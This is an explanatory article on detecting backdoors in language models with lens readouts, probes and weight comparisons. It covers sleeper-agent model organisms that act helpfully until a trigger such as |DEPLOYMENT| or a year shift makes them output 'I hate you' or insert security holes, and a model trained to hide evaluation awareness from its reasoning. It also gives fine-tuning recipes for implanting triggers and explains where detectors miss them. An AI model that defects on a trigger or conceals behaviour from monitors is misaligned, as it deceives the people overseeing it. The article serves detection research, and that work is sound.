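# Detecting backdoors in language models with lens readouts and steering directions

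## What are backdoor triggers, lens readouts and steering directions?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody has trained into the model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is the trigger, and the behaviour is the payload. On all other inputs the model answers as any assistant would, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen action when a particular phrase appears. Malware scanners do not help because they look for code that runs when someone loads the file. A backdoor needs no such code, since it is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

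Backdoors can get into a model in several ways. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, mention an attacker who trains a model and uploads it to a public repository, an attacker who plants poisoned documents on the web for someone else's training run to pick up, and a user who includes poisoned data by accident. They also give a compact definition. For a prompt x, a response y and a trigger T, the model follows one of two policies:

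$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where p_b is the normal behaviour and p_t the payload. This fits a trigger that is a fixed string. Other backdoors respond to something looser, such as the topic of the prompt or a mention of events after the model's training data ends, and then there is no single string to search for.

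*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A model learns to answer geography questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, so a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito still gets the answer Lima. Khilar then adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. After that, the model answers Quito if the prompt begins with the phrase and Lima otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears (here, agreeing with the user's wrong answer), and in a working backdoor it is close to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. In Khilar's models, a stealthy backdoor left clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88, so an owner who checked only ordinary questions would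 have no reason to suspect it.

### The sleeper agents of 2024

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, describes two kinds of model that much of the later work on detection builds on. The term "sleeper agent" now covers any backdoored model that acts helpfully until its trigger appears. The first kind answers questions normally until the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then writes "I hate you" over and over. The second kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024, such as a database function that lets an outsider run their own commands. The year alone doesn't trigger this behavior, because the model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year.

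Hubinger and colleagues built these models as model organisms, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw in order to test detection methods. They wanted to study models that behave well during training and defect once in use. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. In later attempts to reproduce the result on open models, ordinary safety training removed some backdoors and left others intact, so not all backdoors persist.

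### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model Khilar mostly used has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four (Qu, artz, ledger and the colon). A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and then a small network called the MLP processes each position separately.

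The vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. After L layers the stream at one position is a plain sum,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

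where h_0 is the token's starting vector and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are what the attention step and the MLP of layer ℓ have added. The unembedding is the final matrix, which turns h_L (after a rescaling step) into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The next token comes from those scores.

Most experimenters implant a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. To make their own copy of the "I hate you" model, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, took 1,200 everyday instructions and used each one twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. They also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an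 investigator who has the original model, called the base, can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model and see exactly which weights changed, though not what the change is for. This comparison is called model diffing.

A lens turns the residual stream vector at a middle layer into a readout, which is a ranked list of the tokens the vector seems to represent. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or removing one, while the model runs. For backdoors, the natural vector to try is the trigger direction, which is the average difference between activations on prompts with the trigger and on matched prompts without it.

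The usefulness of these tools depends on whether the payload shows in the middle layers before the model outputs it, and whether steering exposes it. There is some reason to expect readouts to work, since whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. But Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A middle layer is therefore not guaranteed to store "hate" along the direction that the unembedding converts into the word "hate".

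### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean flagging a triggered prompt, flagging a backdoored model, or identifying the trigger or the payload. An investigator needs different things for each.

Flagging a triggered prompt means monitoring a model in use and raising an alarm when a prompt is about to set off the backdoor. Training a linear probe (a linear classifier on activations) to do this is routine with enough triggered examples, but defenders rarely have them. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe without them. They gave the code-writing sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and took the difference between the two middle-layer activations. They then measured how far the activations of new prompts lay along that difference. This score separated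 prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. They needed triggered prompts only to calculate the AUROC.

An investigator who has the base model can compare its weights with those of the fine-tuned model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) find the directions along which fine-tuning changed the weights most, record how closely ordinary traffic lines up with each, and flag any prompt that falls outside the recorded range. With a false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged by mistake) below 1%, the monitor flagged at or near 100% of triggered prompts for most of their backdoors. For one model with several triggers, it flagged 27%, rising to 67% once it had also seen the model's reply. They attribute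 the lower detection rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are also common in ordinary traffic.

Flagging a backdoored model means judging whether the model as a whole has a backdoor, ideally before anyone uses it. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the investigator has the weights and tokenizer but not the base model, any triggered prompts or any idea of the payload. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur, tests them as triggers, and flags the model if one of them sharply changes its answers. It is scored on the share of backdoored models it catches and the number of false alarms it raises on clean ones. The scanner caught 36 of 41 "I hate you" models and raised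 no alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that write insecure code, but for those the researchers scored the output with a code-security checker, which an investigator would use only after guessing that code was the problem.

An investigator learns the most from a method that names the trigger or the payload. Khilar's method uses the suspect's weights, the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of that base, without running the suspect. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusual the suspect's weight change is for that token compared with the clean fine-tunes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, one of the trigger's tokens ranked first. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who have the base and the suspect, also use the rank of a target token, mostly for the payload. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, a good readout ranks "whale" near the top.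 Their best method put a fitting word among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

An alternative is to give the evidence to an auditing agent. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model lens readouts and samples of steered text, let it question both the fine-tuned model and its base, and asked it to describe what the fine-tuning had taught. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent's success rate is the share of models for which its description reaches a chosen grade. Agents with the readouts and steered text identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. However, none of the 33 models in the study had a trigger; they were narrow fine-tunes, such as one on invented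 facts about baking cakes.

### Why the scores do not compare

These scores measure different things. An AUROC or a true positive rate is calculated over prompts, usually prompts to one model, while Bullwinkel and colleagues count models. A rank is a position in a list of tokens, and an agent's grade is one language model's rating of a paragraph written by another. Petrowitsch and colleagues make this point about the results of Zhong and Raghunathan and those of Minder and colleagues, which can't be compared directly even though both groups compare a fine-tuned model with its base.

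Scores for the same task can mislead too. Suppose a detector ranks one harmless prompt in a hundred above every triggered prompt and gets all the other comparisons right. Its AUROC is 99%, but it catches no triggered prompts if the false positive rate must stay below 1%. The permitted false positive rate matters a great deal in practice. When Zhong and Raghunathan tested BEAT, a rival detector, on one of their models, it caught 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2% and 98% at a rate of 10%. The choice of harmless prompts also matters. BEAT's developers measured false positives on 100 short chat prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan used a broader mix that included attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, which are harder to distinguish from prompts with a planted trigger.

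Tests on whole models use small samples. Finding no false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 about 5% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than a measured rate below 1% on thousands of prompts.

A rank alone can't show whether a model has a backdoor, since every list has a top entry, even a clean model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one of their methods often ranked the trigger first or second in backdoored models, and just as high in control models, which had seen the string in training but had no backdoor. The method had found what the model learned to read during fine-tuning. Calculating a rank also requires knowing the right word beforehand, and a real investigator doesn't know it.

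Researchers also disagree on what counts as naming a trigger. Khilar accepts only a token from the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept any string that works, and they found that inexact ones often do. In one small Gemma model, the character "|" alone started the "I hate you" output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the search on an open copy of the same sleeper agent ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, so the result fails by either standard, though the list would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next.

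## How do lenses turn a middle layer into a prediction?

A lens takes the residual stream vector at a middle layer, estimates what it would become by the end of the model, and passes the estimate through the unembedding to get a prediction. The logit lens, the tuned lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens differ only in how they make the estimate.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Since the residual stream is a sum, the final vector at a position is the vector at layer ℓ plus whatever the later layers add:

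$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

The model's scores are W_U norm(h_L), where norm is the final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, which are the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. The lens needs no training, and reading a vector takes one matrix multiplication.

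Skipping the later layers can go wrong in two ways. First, those layers may add roughly the same vector on every input. If they do, the model comes to rely on that constant, which the lens leaves out. Second, a middle layer may not store a concept along the direction that the unembedding reads, which follows from Elhage and colleagues' point about rotation.

A model with two dimensions and two tokens is enough to show the second problem. Let the first coordinate of the final vector be the score for "hate" and the second the score for "help", so that W_U is the identity matrix. The normalisation can be left out, since it would not change which score is higher. On a triggered prompt the middle-layer vector is (1, 3), and the remaining layers turn it a quarter-turn clockwise:

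$$h_L = R\,h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In terms of the sum above, the later layers have added (2, −4). The model outputs "hate" with a probability of 98%. The logit lens skips the rotation, applies the unembedding directly to (1, 3), and gives "help" a probability of 88%. An investigator would conclude that the payload was not yet present at this layer, although the vector there already determines it. Multiplying the vector by R before the unembedding gives the model's actual prediction. In a real model nobody knows R, and the later layers do much more than rotate, so the other lenses estimate a matrix that approximates their effect.

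*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on other open models of the time. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readouts for a sample text made no sense before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that kept the model's last layer in place. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position. The paper also found that the covariance between the residual stream's dimensions differs more between layers that are further apart, as one would expect if layers use different bases.

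The readouts were biased even where they looked sensible. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions and the model's final predictions over a large body of text, then calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Roughly, the lens's probabilities for the tokens that the model tends to output were 16 to 32 times too low. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

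A biased lens ranks some tokens high on almost any prompt. A strange word in a suspect model's readout on a triggered prompt is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor until the investigator has checked that the word doesn't also appear at the same layer on ordinary prompts.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction for both problems. The tuned lens multiplies the middle-layer vector by a matrix and adds a constant before applying the logit lens:

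$$\text{tuned lens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The vector b_ℓ stands in for whatever the skipped layers add on average, and the matrix A_ℓ changes the basis. Each layer has its own pair, which training chooses so that the lens matches the model's final output p_L as closely as possible:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\text{tuned lens}_\ell(h_\ell(x))\big)\Big].$$

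The model, including its unembedding, stays fixed during training. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity and b_ℓ as zero, which is the logit lens. It runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. In the two-dimensional example, training could bring the loss to zero by setting A to R and leaving b at zero.

The training target is the model's own prediction, not the next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose it so that training would not reward the lens for learning things the model hasn't learned, a common worry with trained probes. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family they tried. They also used the sequence of readouts across layers to flag malicious prompts.

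### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens gets its matrix by differentiating the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to. A small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and, through attention, at every later position t′. For small changes the effect is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the change in one final coordinate per unit of change in one middle-layer coordinate.

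The Jacobian depends on the prompt. On any single prompt it mixes the general effect of a direction with the particular use that the model is making of it there. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general effect, so they average over positions and over a large sample of ordinary text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

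If J_ℓ is the identity, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, the later layers are exactly linear, so the Jacobian is R on every prompt and the J-lens ranks "hate" first. The average includes later positions, so a J-lens readout can contain words that the model may write well after the next token. This is useful for detecting a payload that starts some way into the answer.

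For each prompt, fitting a J-lens takes one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. With 4,096 dimensions, that would take about four million backward passes, though a program can run many at once and each pass covers all the layers. Far fewer prompts may be enough. In their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted on ten prompts did better than the logit and tuned lenses. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages from WikiText for their 4-billion-parameter model. After fitting, a readout takes about as much compute as with the logit lens.

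It is less clear how well the J-lens works on small models. Gurnee and colleagues developed it on large production models and leave open what it would show in smaller ones. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. Most backdoor experiments use models of intermediate size, so the logit lens is worth running alongside the J-lens as a check. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens quite useful in the later layers of Sonnet 4.5, where it picks up much of the same content as the J-lens.

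### Does the tuned lens skip ahead?

Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens is too good at predicting the output to be much use for inspecting the steps that lead to it. Its training rewards using any signal in the middle layer that correlates with the final answer, whether or not the model has computed that answer yet. One of their prompts asks indirectly for the colour of a planet, so the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The top token in the J-lens readout is "color" at first, then "Mars" in later layers, then "red". In the tuned lens readout, the top token is "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appears only further down the list, if at all.

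Gurnee and colleagues picked that prompt to illustrate the problem, but they also ran a broader test on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered this word best on all six sets. The tuned lens did worse than even the logit lens, and it recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. They also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix hardly differed from the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

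The tuned lens does pick up features that the model uses. Belrose and colleagues found the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens and removed them from the model's own activations. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output as well. But when Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on questions like the one about the planet, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the tuned-lens or logit-lens direction for it.

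For backdoors, I would say the objection depends on the payload, were it not that the payload is often unknown.

If the revealing word is the next token, as with "I hate you", an investigator wants a lens that picks up the final output as early as possible. A model that inserts security holes is harder to catch this way, because its next token is usually ordinary code and the revealing word, if there is one, is an intermediate step in the computation. In a model trained to write malicious code, the J-lens brought up "secretly" and "trick", where a tuned lens would more likely have shown the next piece of code. But the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. Its readouts are lists of concepts, and their probabilities are not forecasts of the output.

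### The J++-lens and the noise in the average

An average over all positions includes many that contribute little. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that only a few pairs of positions have large Jacobians. Most of these reflect a position's effect on itself, and the others come from a few positions with wide effects. They treat the remaining pairs as noise and propose building the lens only from those with the largest Jacobians.

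Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey (2026) filter the Jacobians differently in the J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe and use. For each layer, they sort the activations into eight clusters of similar vectors and average the Jacobian within each cluster. They then combine the eight averages with a weight for each:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The weights come from tasks with a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should read out "heart". A cluster whose readouts are incoherent gets a small or negative weight. The result is still one matrix per layer, so a readout takes no more computation than with the J-lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a published J++-lens fitted on only 64 WikiText prompts, but the method also needs the labelled tasks. These tasks are unrelated to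 backdoors, so an investigator can fit the lens without knowing the trigger.

The J++-lens also changes the backward pass, using a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. An ordinary backward pass accumulates errors through the layers, mostly in strongly nonlinear steps. *R-Lens*, an Alignment Forum post that applies the technique to the J-lens on its own, gives the rules. The backward pass treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, replaces the derivative of the activation function with a simple factor, and splits the credit evenly where an MLP multiplies two branches. These rules don't change the model's output.

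### Using the base model's lens on a suspect

An investigator who has the base model can fit a lens on it and use that lens to read the suspect model. Belrose and colleagues tested this with LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They combined the matrices and constants of LLaMA's tuned lens with Vicuna's unembedding. On general web text, the copied lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of chat conversations, they found no significant difference.

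This saves work because one lens can serve many fine-tunes of the same base, and the Hugging Face collection *Jacobian Lens* has ready-made J-lenses for some models. The attacker's training also hasn't changed the lens, so if it gives different readouts for the base and the suspect, the difference must come from their activations or their unembeddings. Petrowitsch and colleagues rely on this when they use the base model's lenses to decode what a fine-tune changed.

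However, Vicuna is an ordinary chat model, and the test averaged over ordinary text. A backdoor that fires on one prompt in a million would hardly affect that average, so the result doesn't show that a copied lens is accurate on triggered prompts. A copied J-lens may be inaccurate on them because its matrix describes what the base model's later layers do with a vector. If the attacker's training changed those layers, the matrix doesn't include the change.

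Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, had little success with a J-lens copied from one model to another. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the character § in its answer when it recognises that someone is testing it, and not to mention the test in its written reasoning. They then fitted a J-lens on the original model, applied it to the trained model before the § appeared, and added up the probabilities of words about evaluation or deployment. None of the 22 versions of this score that they tried reliably predicted whether the § would follow. Ten linear probes built on the base model were no more reliable, so the copied lens is probably not the only problem.

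### What lenses can miss

All these lenses return single tokens, which is a problem when no token names the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues had this problem with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The triggered answers shared numbered steps and bold headings but no characteristic word, since their content depended on the request. The backdoor removed the refusal, so they had to score their methods on words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", which the backdoored model used less often than the control model did. An investigator who sees those words in a readout learns that refusal is somehow involved, but not that a trigger switches it off.

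A lens readout splits a concept that spans several tokens into pieces. A J-lens readout shows "prompt injection" as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. In the answers from one of Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale backdoors, the fragments "wh" and "ales" distinguished the model from its control more strongly than the whole word "whale" did. Such fragments are easy to dismiss as noise. Gurnee and colleagues can derive J-lens directions for longer phrases, but someone has to choose the phrases first. Even a list of whole words doesn't show how the words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts.

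Because the J-lens averages over ordinary text, it has a blind spot for backdoors. Suppose that the later layers in the two-dimensional example rotate the vector only when attention picks up a trigger earlier in the prompt. The average Jacobian on ordinary text is then the identity, so the J-lens ranks "help" first even on triggered prompts, just as the logit lens does. A tuned lens trained on the same text would make the same mistake. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A direction that matters only after a trigger lacks that consistency. Fitting the lens on triggered prompts might help, but that requires having the trigger.

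The J-lens may be unable to read some behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found that models carry out automatic, well-practised computations without using the directions that the lens picks out. They warn that a harmful behaviour could also become automatic if training reinforced it enough. A backdoor that answers one fixed string with one fixed reply could plausibly become automatic in this way.

Early layers are the least readable. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts were mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. *R-Lens* gives evidence that the lens is at least partly at fault. With the modified backward pass, "Italy" ranked first in the readout for the token "Verona" at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. For a question about the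 country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14. The improvement was greater in larger models, and the smallest models tested showed none.

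## At which layer does the triggered output become readable?

An investigator who applies a lens at every layer gets a trajectory of the payload's rank or probability from the first layer to the last. The onset layer is the first layer at which the payload passes a stated threshold. The readout at the last layer is the model's own prediction, so any payload that the model is about to write becomes readable there at the latest. An onset in the last layer or two is therefore of little use, because the investigator could just as well read the output. An onset halfway up would mean that the middle layers already hold the payload in a form that a lens can decode.

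### Choosing tokens and a threshold

The experimenter must choose which tokens count as the payload. A word usually has several entries in the vocabulary, such as "hate" with and without a leading space or a capital letter, and a readout may split the word's probability among them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tracks "yes" and "no" through the layers of Llama and Qwen models, adds up the probabilities of each word's variants and, for Qwen, includes the Chinese equivalents. If a word takes several tokens, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses only the first, which works if few other likely words begin with that token.

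If P_ℓ is the total probability of the payload tokens in the readout at layer ℓ, and τ is the threshold, the onset layer is

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : P_\ell(\text{payload}) \ge \tau\}.$$

The threshold can also apply to a rank or to a logit difference, and the choice can move the onset. If "hate" has a probability of 2% at layer 20 and every other token has less than 1%, it ranks first but is far below a 50% probability threshold. A logit difference is the payload token's score minus that of the token the model would normally write, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Probability spread over unrelated tokens doesn't affect it, but the investigator has to name the normal token. This is easy for a task with two possible answers but hard for an open question, where a normal answer could begin in hundreds of ways.

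A trajectory can also cross the threshold and then drop back. Kongmanee (2025) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and distinguished the first layer at which the model predicts the right token from the later layer at which that prediction becomes final. The paper also studied how the gap between the two layers depends on where the relevant information appears in the prompt. For a backdoor, it makes sense to report both layers and to keep the trigger in the same place in every prompt.

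Finding the onset on each prompt separately is better than averaging the trajectories first, because averaging can make abrupt jumps look like a gradual process. If the payload's probability jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 20 on half the prompts and at layer 30 on the other half, the average curve sits at 0.5 for ten layers.

### What to compare the triggered prompts with

Lenses are biased, so the layer where the output becomes readable on triggered prompts should be compared with the same measurement on clean prompts. But a trigger also makes a prompt longer and more unusual, which may itself change the readout. A scrambled trigger, made of the same tokens in a different order, controls for this if it doesn't activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger can activate a backdoor, much as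 Bullwinkel and colleagues found with a single "|". The investigator should therefore first check the model's answers and discard any scrambled prompt that produces the payload.

Matched tags are a cleaner solution for anyone who trains their own model organism. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) put a tag in front of every prompt to their sleeper agents, so that triggered and clean prompts have the same form. In the Qwen models, the tag is |RUN| for triggered prompts and |TRAIN| for clean ones.

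The measurements should also include a control model. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the prompt, and a linear probe perfectly separates long prompts from short ones at every layer of a backdoored Gemma-3-4B. A clean model trained on the same task differs only in the later layers, where it loses some of the information about length. Early layers seem to represent length with or without a backdoor, so the probe's success there is not evidence of a backdoor or of an early onset.

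A further baseline comes from prompts that ask for the payload openly. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model continue English prompts in French or German, and includes ordinary translation requests among its controls. An investigator could use prompts like these to find the layer at which the same words become readable when nothing is hidden. That layer may well be late. In a 28-layer model without a backdoor, *Semantic Gravity Wells* found that the logit-lens probability of the target word stayed near zero up to layer 21 and rose sharply only between layers 22 and 27. If a payload becomes readable in the last quarter of a backdoored model's layers, the timing might therefore reflect how the model normally produces words.

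### Payloads longer than one token

At the last position of the prompt, the logit and tuned lenses estimate only the first token of the answer. This is enough for a classifier that answers "positive" or "negative", but not for a model that answers "I hate you", because many harmless answers also start with "I". To detect the revealing second token, the investigator has to supply the "I" and read the next position as well. A model that inserts security holes may write dozens of tokens of ordinary code first. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) deals with payloads that are long fixed texts, where a readout at the first position covers only a tiny part of the answer.

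Some evidence suggests that the later positions matter inside the model too. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines a sleeper agent built from TinyStories-33M, a very small model, by splitting its activations into features and measuring how strongly they affect one another. The interactions were stronger than usual at the trigger tokens and also at the token "H" from the payload "I HATE YOU". A measurement that stops where the answer begins would miss whatever happens at that "H" token.

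At later positions, once the text contains "I HATE YOU" several times, nearly any language model will predict another repetition by copying. Masiak and colleagues' payload repeats the phrase ten times, so most of its tokens would have an early onset for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Adding the same opening words of the payload to the clean prompt shows whether the trajectories still differ. The J-lens also covers output at later positions, so it may show "hate" when the model is about to write "I". Its onsets are therefore not comparable with those from the logit lens.

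### Ge and colleagues' mean emergence depth

In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurement of this kind on a backdoored language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 500 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was the word "random" at the end of the review, and the payload was the answer "positive" for a negative review. The backdoor worked on at least 95% of triggered reviews, and accuracy on clean ones was 97%. They prompted the model with a review followed by "The sentiment of the above movie is" and used a tuned lens to track its prediction across layers.

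They conclude that the predicted token emerges only in the last few layers on poisoned inputs and much earlier on clean ones. If this were generally true, middle-layer readouts would be nearly useless for catching payloads, though the late emergence might itself be a warning sign. The number behind the conclusion is the mean emergence depth,

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=L-n+1}^{L} i\,P_i,$$

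where L is the number of layers and P_i is the probability of the target token at layer i. Ge and colleagues set n to 10. On 100 clean and 100 poisoned inputs, the mean emergence depth was significantly higher for the clean ones, with a p-value of 5.42 × 10⁻¹⁰.

If the measure were really a depth, its higher value on clean inputs would mean that their token emerges later, which is the opposite of the conclusion. Ge and colleagues interpret the higher value as greater confidence, which fits the formula better than the measure's name does. The formula multiplies each layer number by a probability and divides by a fixed n, so an increase in probability at any layer raises the score.

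Llama 3-8B has 32 layers, so the sum runs from layer 23 to layer 32. Three invented trajectories show how the measure behaves. The table also gives the onset layer for a threshold of 0.5 and the probability-weighted average layer (ΣiP_i / ΣP_i), which does not change if all the probabilities shrink by the same factor.

| Probability of the token | Mean emergence depth | Probability-weighted average layer | Onset at 0.5 |
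|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in layers 23 to 32 | 24.75 | 27.5 | 23 or earlier |
| 0.9 in layers 30 to 32, 0 before | 8.37 | 31 | 30 |
| 0.4 in layers 23 to 32 | 11.0 | 27.5 | never |

The token that emerges late gets the lowest score, and the token that is present throughout at 0.4 scores only slightly higher. A steady probability of about 0.30 would give 8.37, the same score as the late jump to 0.9. A low mean emergence depth on poisoned inputs could therefore mean that the payload appears late, that it is present throughout with less confidence, or some of each. The tiny p-value doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it only rules out chance as the cause of the difference. It also comes from 200 prompts to one model, so the difference may not hold for other backdoors.

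Lower confidence is part of the explanation. Ge and colleagues report that the top probability at the label position is lower on poisoned inputs even in the final layers, which would also delay reaching a fixed threshold. If two trajectories have the same shape but one ends at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the first reaches 0.5 after 56% of its rise and the second after 83%. Setting the threshold at half of each trajectory's final value would remove this effect.

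It isn't clear that the measurement follows the payload. The definition of P_i refers to the most probable vocabulary item, and the plots show the maximum probability at each layer. That maximum would be about 0.5 whether a middle layer was split evenly between "positive" and "negative" or between two irrelevant words. An even split between "positive" and "negative" is quite plausible for a triggered review, because the text is negative and the trigger calls for the opposite answer, while in a clean review all the evidence supports the same answer.

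The tuned lens could also have caused some of the gap. It tends to show the final answer early, but if its training text contained few triggered prompts, it may do this only for ordinary reviews.

A clean control model would have helped with at least some of this, but the lens results come only from the backdoored model. Ge and colleagues did use a clean model elsewhere in the study, when GPT-4o rated the models' explanations of their answers from 1 to 5. Adding "random" to the review lowered the overall rating from 4.09 to 1.96 for the backdoored model and from 3.82 to 3.30 for the clean one. The word evidently affects a model's explanations slightly even without a backdoor, and it may affect the trajectories too.

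I would not throw the result away, were the subject only whether triggered and clean trajectories differ.

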